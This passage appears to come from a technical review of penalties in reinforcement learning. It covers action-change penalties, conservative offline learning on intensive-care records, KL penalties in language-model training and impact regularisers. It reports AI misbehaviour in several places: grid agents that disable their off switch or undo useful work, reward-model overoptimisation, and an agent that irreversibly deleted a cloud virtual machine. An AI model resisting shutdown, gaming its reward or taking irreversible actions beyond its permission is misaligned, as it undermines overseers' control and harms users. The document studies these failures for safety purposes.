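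They then trained a single controller to imitate this specialist and two other policies, and improved it with further reinforcement learning. On the difficult new movements, it succeeded in 94.89% of attempts, with an average squared change of 1.03. But a controller that imitated only one general policy succeeded almost as often (94.63%), with an average squared change of 0.56. This second controller was nearly as smooth as the standard controller, so most of the improvement did not require rougher control.

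**Bounded penalties.** Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, reward small changes instead of penalising large ones. For each joint, the reward is proportional to

exp(−|a_t − a_(t−1)| / σ)

where σ sets how quickly the reward falls. If σ is 1, the joint earns 1 for no change, 0.37 for a change of 1 and almost nothing for a change of 5 or 10. An emergency jump therefore loses at most one step's reward, however large it is.

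This makes the method unsuitable where large changes do disproportionate harm, so it would be a poor choice for norepinephrine. A single jump of 10 followed by nine steps without change reduces the reward by 1 in total, while ten steps of 1 reduce it by 6.3. The method therefore discourages constant small adjustments more than rare large ones.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues chose this form for a different reason. In their training method, breaking a safety limit multiplies the whole reward by 1 − δ, where δ grows with the size of the violation. This would also shrink an ordinary penalty. A penalty of 2 for abrupt movement would fall to 1.5 if δ were 0.25, and to zero if the violation were serious enough to make δ equal 1. Violent movements tend to break safety limits, so the penalty would be weakest when it was most needed. If every part of the reward is positive, a violation can only reduce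 the total.

A designer can also set a **hard rate limit**, which stops the command from changing by more than a fixed amount per step. This protects the motors in every state, including ones that never occurred in training, but it is a poor way to remove jitter. In the example, a limit of 2 lets the robot reach 9 in five steps but leaves all the jitter, because the jitter changes the command by only 2 per step. A limit of 0.4 removes as much jitter as a penalty weight of 2, but the robot needs 23 steps to reach 9 and falls.

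The two can work together. With k = 2 and a limit of 2 per step, the robot still removes 80% of the jitter, never makes a larger change than the motors can take, and reaches 9 in seven steps. The policy should observe the previous command, because the limit makes the next command depend on it.

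## Experiments on keeping a policy close to expert behaviour

An action-change penalty compares a policy's action with its previous one. Researchers who train policies on hospital records more often use conservatism, which keeps the policy close to the treatments clinicians gave. Conservatism is mainly meant to stop the policy from choosing treatments that look good only because few patients received them. It can also lead the policy to copy clinicians' small treatment changes, depending on what the state includes, and their bad habits.

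### Why training overrates rare actions

A policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value, as the AI Clinician does, tends to favour rare actions whose estimates happen to be too high. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains that training only on records does not correct this, because the agent can't try the action, get a disappointing reward and lower its estimate. The error also spreads, because the value of each action includes the estimated value of what the policy would do next. If the estimate for one treatment is 10 points too high, earlier treatments that lead to it look better too.

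A general remedy is to subtract an allowance for uncertainty. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, writes the adjusted value as

q(s, a) − λU(s, a)

where U is roughly proportional to 1/√n, and n is the number of times the records contain action a in state s. For the woman recovering from bypass surgery, the rare treatment had 6 survivors out of 6 and the common one 148 out of 161. If the survival rates serve as values, U equals 1/√n and λ is 0.5, the rare treatment scores 1.00 − 0.20 = 0.80 and the common one 0.92 − 0.04 = 0.88. The common treatment now wins.

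Conservative Q-learning achieves something similar without counting. In each state, training minimises

α(E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_β[Q(s, a)]) + ½ E_β[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

Here E_μ is an average over the actions that the current estimates favour, E_β is an average over the recorded actions, and y is the usual training target, the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The part in round brackets lowers the values of favoured actions and raises those of recorded ones, and α sets its weight. If μ and y are fixed, setting the derivative to zero gives

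Q(s, a) = y − α(μ(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1)

where π_β is the behaviour policy. Suppose the estimates favour a jump to the top dose half of the time, but clinicians made that jump in only 1% of such cases. Its value falls by 49α. A treatment that the estimates also favour half of the time, but that clinicians gave in 60% of cases, gains about 0.17α.

Kumar and colleagues proved that a large enough α makes the policy's estimated overall value very unlikely to exceed its true value, although estimates for single actions can still be too high. On many simulated benchmarks, the method earned two to five times as much reward as earlier methods. The guarantee requires a smaller α as the number of records grows. This suits an expert who takes small steps because she is uncertain, since she should become less cautious as evidence accumulates. However, extra records do not help with a treatment that clinicians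 never give.

### Penalising distance from the experts

A designer can also penalise the policy itself for differing from the behaviour policy. In the general form that Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the policy π maximises

E_π[Q(s, a)] − b D(π, π_β)

where D measures how far apart the two policies are and b sets the weight. They tested many versions on four simulated robots and found that simple ones did about as well as complicated ones. A popular choice for D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

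D = Σ π(a|s) ln(π(a|s)/π_β(a|s))

which is zero when the policies give every action the same probability. The best policy in each state is then

π(a|s) ∝ π_β(a|s) × exp(Q(s, a)/b)

Suppose clinicians keep the dose 80% of the time and raise it 20% of the time, and the value of raising it is 1 higher than that of keeping it. With b = 1, keeping the dose has a weight of 0.8 and raising it has a weight of 0.2 × e ≈ 0.54, so the policy keeps the dose about 60% of the time (0.8/1.34).

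| Weight of the penalty (b) | How often the policy keeps the dose |
|---|---|
| 2 | 71% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.25 | 7% |

The clinicians' preference for keeping the dose acts like a bonus of b × ln(0.8/0.2), which is 1.39 when b is 1 and 0.69 when b is 0.5. For a jump that clinicians make once in a thousand decisions, the bonus for keeping the dose is 6.7b. The method therefore penalises changes of action, and the size of the penalty comes from the records instead of the designer. The penalty is just as large when clinicians avoid a change out of habit as when the change is dangerous. If clinicians never took an action, the policy never takes it either, however high its estimated value.

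This limits the method to the skill of the people it learns from. *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) names its method's reliance on expert or near-expert data as the main limitation. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a simple example in which the best action was (0, 0) but the recorded actions clustered around (2, 2). Policies trained with three common penalties all settled between the two.

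A penalty on changes in action does not have this lasting effect. Suppose the best dose is 10 and an agent that looks one step ahead starts at 0. With a squared penalty of weight 1 on the change from its last dose, the agent halves the remaining gap at each step, because the dose it is compared with also moves towards 10. If the same penalty applies to the distance from an expert who always gives 0, the agent gives 5 every time, because the expert's dose stays fixed.

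The 2026 paper's remedy is to replace a recorded action with the policy's action whenever the value estimates point more clearly towards the latter. In one task with a simulated hopping robot, this raised a basic method's score from 98.0 to 111.6. But the remedy relies on the same value estimates that conservatism guards against, so training gives less weight to replacements with unusual values.

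In theory, a distance penalty can be enough without also lowering values. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) proves this for an otherwise ordinary form of Q-learning. The number of records its guarantee requires includes the factor e^(H(H+1)/b), where H is the number of decisions. For five decisions with b = 1, that factor is e^30, or about ten trillion. This is a worst-case figure, but the guarantee is of little use for an intensive-care stay with twenty decisions.

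### How the state can erase the experts' inertia

Keeping a policy close to expert behaviour preserves the experts' preference for small changes only if the state includes the previous action. Suppose patients with the same recorded condition are spread evenly over ten doses, and clinicians keep the current dose 80% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among the other nine.

If the state includes the previous dose, the behaviour policy gives that dose a probability of 80%. If the state omits it, the behaviour policy averages over all these patients and gives every dose a probability of 10%. A policy that copies these averaged probabilities exactly has zero distance from the clinicians, yet it changes the dose 90% of the time instead of 20%. A policy that always picks one dose per state would be steadier, but could still change the dose sharply when the patient moves to another state.

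Wu and colleagues define the behaviour policy as the probability of each action in a given state, even if several different policies produced the data. Their method therefore averages the behaviour of a cautious doctor and a bold one into a policy that neither follows.

In *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024) used real patient records to model clinicians' decisions in arthritis, suspected Alzheimer's disease, sepsis and chronic lung disease. Simple models that ignored patients' histories fitted the decisions substantially worse than models that used those histories. Adding a few recent items and summaries from the history, such as the last treatment, made the simple models competitive.

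### A guard that reduced dose changes

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, measured the average change between successive recommendations from policies that could choose any amount of fluid and vasopressor every four hours. They used records of 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis.

Their *guard* estimates how common each combination of patient condition and treatment is in the records, and training discourages policies that stray outside the common combinations. Like conservative Q-learning, the guard discourages rare treatments, but it also discourages a series of ordinary treatments that would lead to a condition the records hardly cover.

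The table gives the policy's average change in vasopressor dose as a multiple of the clinicians' average change. "Agreement" is the share of recommendations close to the clinicians' treatment. "Intensification" is how often the policy increased treatment when the patient's oxygen or urine output was low.

| | Change in vasopressor dose | Agreement | Intensification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conservative Q-learning** | 0.96 | 79% | 13% |
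| **The same, with the guard** | 0.72 | 91% | 31% |
| **Learning in a simulation** | 11.6 | almost 0% | 50% |
| **The same, with the guard** | 1.00 | 55% | 45% |

The policy trained in a simulation built from the records changed the dose far more than clinicians did, but with the guard it matched them. Conservative Q-learning came close to the clinicians' figure without a guard. Neither method penalises dose changes.

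The exact match of 1.00 may be a coincidence. With another algorithm that learned in the simulation, the guard reduced the changes from 11.1 times the clinicians' to 0.29 times. The patient's state also omitted the previous vasopressor dose, so the guard could not detect unusual jumps and probably reduced the changes by keeping doses within their usual range. The state omitted blood pressure too, which the drug is meant to raise. The average change can also be small even if a few jumps are dangerous.

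The guard made changes smaller under conservative Q-learning but more than doubled the rate of intensification, so smaller changes do not necessarily mean more therapeutic inertia. Some of the increases may have been wrong, because extra fluid can collect in the lungs and further lower a patient's oxygen.

Yan and colleagues estimate that 1.4% of patients would die under their guarded simulation policy, compared with 6.3% under clinicians. They used the same kind of simulation that the policy learned in, so errors in the simulation may make the policy look safer than it is.

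### Two policies that both resembled clinicians

Policies that stay close to clinicians on average can still treat the sickest patients very differently. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, trained two policies on 47,144 intensive-care stays. Each chose hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative. One was rewarded only for reducing pain, while the other was also penalised, with ten times the weight, if the patient died in hospital or within 30 days of leaving.

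Both policies had the same penalty on the squared difference between their doses and the clinicians', and both agreed closely with clinicians overall. But patients whose treatment resembled the pain-only policy were somewhat more likely to die (a correlation of 0.119), while those whose treatment resembled the other policy were less likely to (−0.316).

The policies differed mainly in how they treated patients with many other illnesses. The pain-only policy tended to give these patients more opioids and less propofol, a sedative. The other policy did the opposite. Neither had access to the patients' diagnoses, so both must have inferred frailty from other information.

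The agreement score could easily hide such differences, because it divides the gap between two doses by the largest recorded dose of the drug. If that maximum is 100 and the clinician gives 5, a policy that recommends 10 has 95% agreement on that dose, even though it recommends double the clinician's dose.

The correlations do not show that either policy would change how many patients die, because sicker patients also receive different treatment, as in the sepsis studies. Romero-Hernández and Camara call their findings preliminary and observational. Still, the study shows that high average agreement with experts is poor evidence of safety, and that the choice of reward still matters when a policy is conservative.

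### Policies that copy the last action

Adding the previous action to the state lets a policy take that action into account, but a policy that imitates experts may then learn to repeat it without learning why the experts repeated it.

In 2019, Felipe Codevilla and colleagues reported that some simulated self-driving cars trained on recorded driving stopped, for example at a red light, and never started again. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a light and the records contain ten commands a second. In 299 of the 300 commands given at a standstill, the driver does not accelerate. A policy that has learned "if stationary, stay stationary" matches 99.7% of these commands, but it never moves off. The researchers found that more training data could make the problem worse. They also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image, so that it had to rely more on the scene.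 This reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

In the same year, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine added the previous action to the input in several standard tasks. The policies still predicted the experts' recorded actions well, but they performed worse when they acted on their own. The researchers then trained a policy that could ignore different parts of its input. To find out which parts it should ignore, they either asked an expert or used trial runs, which are easy in a game but not with patients.

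A policy can often work out the previous action from a series of observations, so leaving that action out of its input does not always stop the policy from relying on it. Chuan Wen and colleagues called this the copycat problem in 2020. They trained a second network to recover the expert's previous action from the policy's internal representation, and trained the policy to make this difficult while still predicting the next action. This improved performance on simulated robots. In 2021 they proposed a simpler remedy, which gives more weight in training to moments when the expert's action changes.

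Repeating the previous action would also score well on hospital records. If clinicians keep the dose in 80 of 100 decisions, a policy that always repeats the last dose is right 80 times without using any other information about the patient. A policy that gets 70 of the 80 unchanged doses and 8 of the 20 changes right scores only 78, even though it has learned something about when to change the dose and the first policy has not. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for decisions where the clinician changed the treatment. The arthritis study makes this easier because it separately models what doctors choose when they switch.

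### Giving more weight to abler clinicians

A policy that perfectly imitated typical doctors would also learn their therapeutic inertia. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating each clinician's ability and learning more from the abler ones.

In a hypothetical example, software recommends a new heart failure drug to three clinicians. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts. A less experienced nurse practitioner agrees with the evidence but has never started the drug alone, so he refers the patient to a specialist. A third clinician accepts because she accepts 95% of recommendations. Only the first decision provides much evidence about whether the drug is right for the patient. If 35 of 50 clinicians refused the recommendation because they lacked confidence, a system that treated every refusal as disagreement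 would wrongly stop recommending the drug.

*Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, from the same group, applies the idea to treatment records. Each clinician i has an ability score κ_i, based on patients' results, and training multiplies the weight of that clinician's decisions by

exp(βκ_i)

In the paper's diabetes simulation, β was 2.5 and the scores ranged from −1.41 for clinicians who seldom increased treatment to 0.83 for the most able group. A decision from the highest-scoring group therefore counted about 270 times as much as one from the lowest-scoring group.

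The group has tested the method only on simulated patients. The table shows the share whose condition came under control.

| | Diabetes | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated clinicians** | 27% | 14% |
| **Equal weights, reward for each stage of progress** | 16% | 14% |
| **Ability weights, reward for each stage of progress** | 17% | 12% |
| **Ability weights, reward only at the end** | 42% | 18% |

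The paper's results do not support its claim that the weighting caused the improvement. The weighting changed little when the reward stayed the same, and the best policy also had a different reward. The paper does not report a comparison using equal weights and a reward only at the end, which could separate the two effects.

Real ability scores would also be much noisier. By chance alone, a clinician with 20 patients and a true success rate of 25% would often have anywhere from 3 to 7 successes, or 15% to 35%. Treating sicker patients would make a clinician look less able. Because the score depends on reaching targets, it could penalise a doctor who rightly accepts a higher blood sugar in a frail patient, unless the target allows for frailty. Singh and colleagues say that validation of their framework's predictions is still under way.

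### The same penalty in language models

Developers of language models often use a distance penalty when they train a model by reinforcement learning. The reference policy π_ref is usually the model as it was before this stage. For a prompt x and an answer y, the penalised reward is

r(x, y) − b ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

In many systems, r comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. This model can be wrong about unusual answers, just as value estimates can be wrong about rare treatments, and training pushes the policy toward answers that the second model overrates.

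In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained policies against small reward models, using a larger one to stand in for human judgement. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its score from the large model first rose and then fell, while its score from the small model kept improving. A penalty for moving away slowed the movement, but in their experiments it gave no better large-model score at a given distance than stopping the training early. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that the penalty can fail altogether if the reward model occasionally makes extremely large errors. A policy can then earn a very high score from a few wrongly scored answers while staying close to its starting point on average.

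Staying close to the original model may also protect abilities that the new reward does not measure. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found that the further a model moved from its original behaviour on a new task, the more it forgot of older ones. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on worked examples, even without an explicit penalty for moving away, because it tended to find solutions closer to the original model.

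Some developers leave the penalty out when a program can check the answers. DAPO, a 2025 method for training models in mathematics, omits it because learning to reason at length takes a model far from its starting point. Overrated answers are also less of a concern when the reward depends on correctness.

The penalty keeps a model's general behaviour close to that of the original model, but it doesn't limit how much the model changes the text it is working on. If the original model rewrites a whole page when asked to correct one sentence, a model that stays close to it will probably do the same.

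## Experiments on penalising side effects

An impact regulariser penalises an agent for moving the world away from a baseline, whatever actions it uses. It is meant for designers who cannot list everything an agent should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to carry a box across a room without breaking vases. The designer could penalise broken vases, but the next room may contain other fragile objects that this penalty doesn't cover.

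With an impact regulariser, the reward at each step becomes

r − λ d(s, s′)

where s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and λ sets the weight. The agent can still make irreversible changes if the reward is large enough. It will break eggs to make an omelette, but it will walk round a vase if the detour takes only a few seconds.

### Two measures of impact

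The simplest choice for d is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. But once the agent has broken one vase it can never get back, so breaking 99 more adds nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed *relative reachability*, which counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

The sum covers all N possible states x. In the simplest version, R(s, x) is 1 if the agent could get from s to x and 0 otherwise. Another version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.

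Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Spilt paint, for instance, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. In their method, *attainable utility preservation*, the designer supplies some extra reward functions, which can be random. The penalty for action a is

Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

where Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect for goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing.

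In one example, an agent starts at the top left of a grid of four squares and has to reach the bottom right, with a vase at the top right. Both routes take two moves, but one goes through the vase. The seven possible states are three with the vase intact and the agent in one of the other squares, and four with the vase broken and the agent in any square. The agent can still reach all seven if it does nothing, but only four after it walks into the vase, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 3/7.

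For attainable utility, suppose there are two extra goals, one giving a point for every step the vase is intact and the other a point for every step the agent spends in the bottom-right square. Each later step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still collect 10 points for the vase and 8.1 for the square. It can collect 0 and 9 if it walks into the vase, or 10 and 9 if it walks down instead.

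| First move | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| **Down, past the vase** | 0 | 0.9 / 18.1 = 0.05 |
| **Right, through the vase** | 3/7 = 0.43 | 10.9 / 18.1 = 0.60 |

Both measures favour the safe route. Attainable utility also slightly penalises the harmless step, because the step brings the agent closer to the bottom right and the measure counts gains as well as losses.

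Turner and colleagues counted gains as well as losses so that the agent would be penalised for disabling its off switch. If the agent would be switched off when it does nothing, disabling the switch keeps all its goals attainable. That is a gain compared with the baseline of doing nothing, so a measure that counts only losses does not penalise it.

### Three baselines and a conveyor belt

When the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for any lasting change since it began, including changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the agent cannot restore the starting state, so it has a reason to take the dish off the belt first. They call such behaviour *interference*. The robot that stepped on a toy train to stop it moving had the same fault.

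The **inaction-from-the-start** baseline is what the world would be like now if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break at step 4 unless the agent lifts it off, which earns 50 points. The agent loses 2 points for every step at which its vase is intact and the baseline's is broken. It therefore loses 34 points if it keeps the vase safe until step 20, but only 6 if it collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt, so that it breaks at step 7. Undoing useful work in this way is called *offsetting*.

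Turner and colleagues proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is then penalised once for lifting the vase, when it earns the reward. Afterwards, leaving the vase where it is counts as doing nothing, so it has no penalty.

This last baseline can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the broken vase. Both groups therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing more, once with its latest action and once without it.

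### Results on small grids

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with each combination of measure and baseline. The table shows what agents did under relative reachability and attainable utility.

| Baseline | Takes the sushi off the belt | Puts the vase back |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting state** | yes | no |
| **Inaction from the start** | no | yes, in most versions |
| **Inaction from the last step** | no | no |

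An agent with no penalty already did well in both tests, scoring 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is the fault under test. These two tests therefore mainly show that a badly chosen penalty can create new problems. A third test showed that a penalty can also help. The agent had to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route jammed the box permanently in a corner. The agent without a penalty took that route, while agents penalised using either measure took the longer one with every baseline.

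Turner and colleagues used five grids, including versions of the vase and box tests and one with an off switch. Their full method passed all five, relative reachability passed three, and an agent without a penalty passed two. Relative reachability failed twice because their version of it used inaction from the start as its baseline and counted only losses. They expected it to pass all five if it used their own baseline and also counted gains. More surprisingly, their method worked with random goals, and as few as five were enough in the box test.

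Both groups had advantages that a designer outside the laboratory would lack. Their best agents could predict exactly what would happen if they did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues also chose, for each penalty, the weight that gave the best true performance, and a designer who could measure true performance would have little need for an impact regulariser.

### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. Green patterns are fragile and earn it no points. The safety score measures how much their final state differs from what it would have been without the agent. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

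Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. The table gives their results for removing red cells on levels with spawners. Each measure has a maximum of 1.

| Penalty weight | Task completed | Damage to green patterns | Disruption of yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
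| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

At a weight of 0.5, the agent did only slightly less damage to the green patterns. It also destroyed most of the yellow cells, because each new yellow cell counted as a change. This is the interference the sushi test predicts. At a weight of 1.5, the agent was safe because it did almost nothing.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), using a single extra goal that a neural network generated from the agent's random exploration. On the easiest creation task, the agent trained with this method caused 27.8% of the side effects of an agent without a penalty. On a version with more green cells, the figure was 63%, and the agent also earned less reward. On the removal task, the method prevented only about a quarter of the side effects. Its best result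 was on the task with spawners, where the agent earned 111% of the unpenalised agent's reward with 39% of the side effects. An agent trained with the starting-state penalty usually earned no reward on that task, but it protected green patterns better than attainable utility preservation did on two of the three tasks where nothing moved by itself.

These results made the method look practical outside toy grids, but the researchers tested the agents on the levels used for training, and results varied between sets of levels. Four or eight extra goals also worked worse than one, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain. When they raised the maximum penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

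Later reinforcement learning work has kept the same framework. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) again uses inaction from the previous step as its baseline, but penalises only negative effects. In the earlier grid tests, penalising only losses led agents to disable the off switch.

### What does "doing nothing" mean for a nurse?

Doing nothing is a single, obvious action in a grid, but for a patient on norepinephrine it could mean either giving no drug or leaving the pump at its current rate. These two baselines have opposite effects.

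Suppose each microgram per minute immediately raises the patient's blood pressure by 5 mmHg, and the impact of a dose is the difference between the pressure it produces and the pressure under the baseline. The patient has been receiving 4 micrograms per minute. The table compares the two schedules from the start of this reference, using a baseline that restarts at every step.

| Schedule | Baseline: no drug | Baseline: the previous dose |
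|---|---|---|
| **4, 5, 6** | 20 + 25 + 30 = 75 | 0 + 5 + 5 = 10 |
| **0, 10, 5** | 0 + 50 + 25 = 75 | 20 + 50 + 25 = 95 |

The impact regulariser penalises the total amount of drug when the baseline is no drug, and cannot distinguish the gentle schedule from the abrupt one. It penalises changes in dose, measured in units of blood pressure, when the baseline is the previous dose. An impact regulariser therefore produces behavioural inertia only if the designer defines inaction as continuing the previous action.

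Using either definition can harm patients. Stopping the drug in one step has no penalty under the no-drug baseline, even if the patient's blood pressure collapses. Under the previous-dose baseline, it has a penalty of 20, even if the patient is recovering from an overdose and should come off the drug at once.

The choice of measure also affects which actions are penalised. Suppose a patient will die without treatment. Death puts nearly every other state out of reach, so treatment increases the number of reachable states, and relative reachability does not penalise it. Attainable utility preservation does, because it penalises gains as well as losses. Penalising gains stops an agent from disabling its off switch, but it would also discourage the agent from saving the patient.

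A designer could instead compare the agent with a human decision-maker. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, in which the reference is the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. The proposal concerns the agent's performance rather than its impact. If a designer used the same reference to measure impact, the agent could treat a patient in shock without a penalty as long as the nurse would have done so. But it would be penalised for departing from the nurse's habits, as under conservatism.

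### Objections and replies

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reviewed the weaknesses of these methods in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. One is that inaction may be dangerous, since a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed a related problem. An agent driving a car on a winding road receives no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the car would have crashed if the agent had done nothing. Both groups suggest using a safe default policy, such as following the road. But someone has to design that policy for each task, which brings back much of the work impact regularisers were meant to save.

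Offsetting is also sometimes desirable. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the baseline is inaction from the last step, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. If the measure counts gains, the agent is penalised again for closing the door, because that saves the vase. Similarly, a nurse who has just raised a dose too far should be free to lower it.

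In 2020 Krakovna and others replied that designers could use inaction from the start as the baseline, which allows all offsetting, and reward the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that it has no reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues objected that many tasks have no clear point of completion, that a large continuing reward could outweigh other damage, and that it would give the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggested protecting only the consequences of the completed task, such as the intact vase, and letting the agent undo everything else. This requires a causal model that distinguishes those consequences from the agent's other effects.

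In a chaotic environment, almost any action changes almost everything, so a penalty on side effects either stops the agent from acting or is too weak to prevent real harm. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had suggested comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact histories. Moving a robot's arm, for example, alters next month's weather but hardly changes the chance of a storm. SafeLife scores agents in a similar way, by averaging over 1,000 later states, but its agents do not train on that score.

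Harmful and harmless changes can also be the same size. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases, so it would release 10 kilograms of poison rather than 30 kilograms of oxygen. A designer can correct this by choosing extra goals that reflect what people value, but must think of the poison in advance.

### Choosing the weight

The range of useful values for the penalty weight λ may be narrow. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who lowers λ in steps could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. In the grids of Turner and colleagues, for example, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, which made every other goal unattainable. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore 1, and the agent never finished if λ was above 1.

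Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent is working. They also bring the attainable-utility penalty to language models, by replacing the agent's ability to pursue other goals with scores from several smaller models. Each of these overseers rates every possible action, and the penalty is the sum of the differences between its ratings of that action and of a cautious default. After each step,

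new λ = old λ + η(loss − α)

where α is the rate of violations that the designer will accept and η sets the speed of adjustment. If α is 0.10 and η is 0.1, one violation raises λ by 0.09 and each step without one lowers it by 0.01.

The method was tested on text adventure games in which some choices involve lying, stealing or hurting people. The table shows averages over ten runs of one game.

| | Violations | Reward |
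|---|---|---|
| **No penalty** | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| **Accepted rate of 15%** | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| **Accepted rate of 10%** | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| **Accepted rate of 5%** | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| **Always the default** | 0% | 35.0 |

At an accepted rate of 15%, the agent committed far fewer violations without losing reward. The games have no "do nothing" option, so the default was the available action with the fewest violations. This avoids dangerous inaction, but only because a language model had already labelled which actions were violations. The method also learns from harm after it has happened. Overman and Bayati say that it is better suited to controlling the long-run rate of violations than to preventing very rare catastrophes, so it would be a poor safeguard against a single fatal dose.

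### Preferences in the state people leave behind

Shah and colleagues replace the general penalty with a guess about what people want, based on the idea that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. If a vase stands unbroken in a room that Alice crosses every day, she has probably been taking care not to break it. The robot considers many possible reward functions and works out how likely it is that someone pursuing each one would have left the world as it is now.

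Suppose Alice would leave the vase intact on 95% of crossings if she cares about it, and on 50% if she doesn't. After one crossing, an intact vase is 1.9 times as likely if she cares as if she doesn't. After ten crossings, it is about 600 times as likely (1.9¹⁰). A robot that starts out 50% confident that she cares would be 66% confident after seeing the vase intact after one crossing, and more than 99% confident if it is still intact after ten.

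The method did well in small simulated rooms. The robot avoided a vase that the stated reward ignored, and it collected apples without instruction because it found some already in a basket. It also replaced the toy train's battery, an action that both side-effect penalties had discouraged. It failed to avoid the vase when it stood where Alice would never have walked, since an intact vase there gave no evidence of her wishes. If the robot did not know where Alice had started, it avoided this vase too, because some of her possible routes would have passed it. In all these tests the researchers gave the robot a complete model of how the room worked and a list of the features that might matter.

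The method can distinguish care from neglect when neglect would have left a visible trace. If a toy train is still running after its first battery should have died, somebody must have replaced the battery. Similarly, if an infusion is still running after its first bag should have emptied, a nurse must have attended to it.

An unchanged dose is much weaker evidence than an intact vase, because neglect leaves the dose unchanged too. Suppose a careful doctor would keep a prescription the same at 90% of visits and a neglectful one at every visit. Ten visits without a change are then only about three times as likely with the neglectful doctor as with the careful one (1/0.9¹⁰), which would raise a 50% belief in neglect to about 74%. Both doctors usually do the same thing, whereas a vase would be very unlikely to stay intact if nobody cared about it. The replaced bag is not conclusive either, since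 a nurse may hang a new one out of habit after the patient has stopped needing the drug.

The inference also depends on how much opportunity people had to act. Shah and colleagues found that if the robot overestimated how long Alice had been at work, it inferred from her two apples that she cared little about them. A system that assumed doctors had plenty of time for each patient could similarly mistake rushed renewals for considered choices. The method would also not infer that people want to keep things they value but did nothing to bring about, such as oxygen in the air. The inferred preferences usually favour the present state of the world, which can conflict with the robot's task.

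### Language-model agents: permission and reversibility

Language models now act through software tools that send messages, change calendars and manage servers. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reports that GPT-5 mistakenly and irreversibly deleted a virtual machine while working on a task in Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Yet few studies from 2025 and 2026 apply the older impact penalties to such agents. One such penalty, relative reachability, compares every pair of states, so a system with a million states would need a trillion comparisons, and an office computer has far more than a million states. Most recent work instead tests whether agents stay within what the user has permitted, or sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them.

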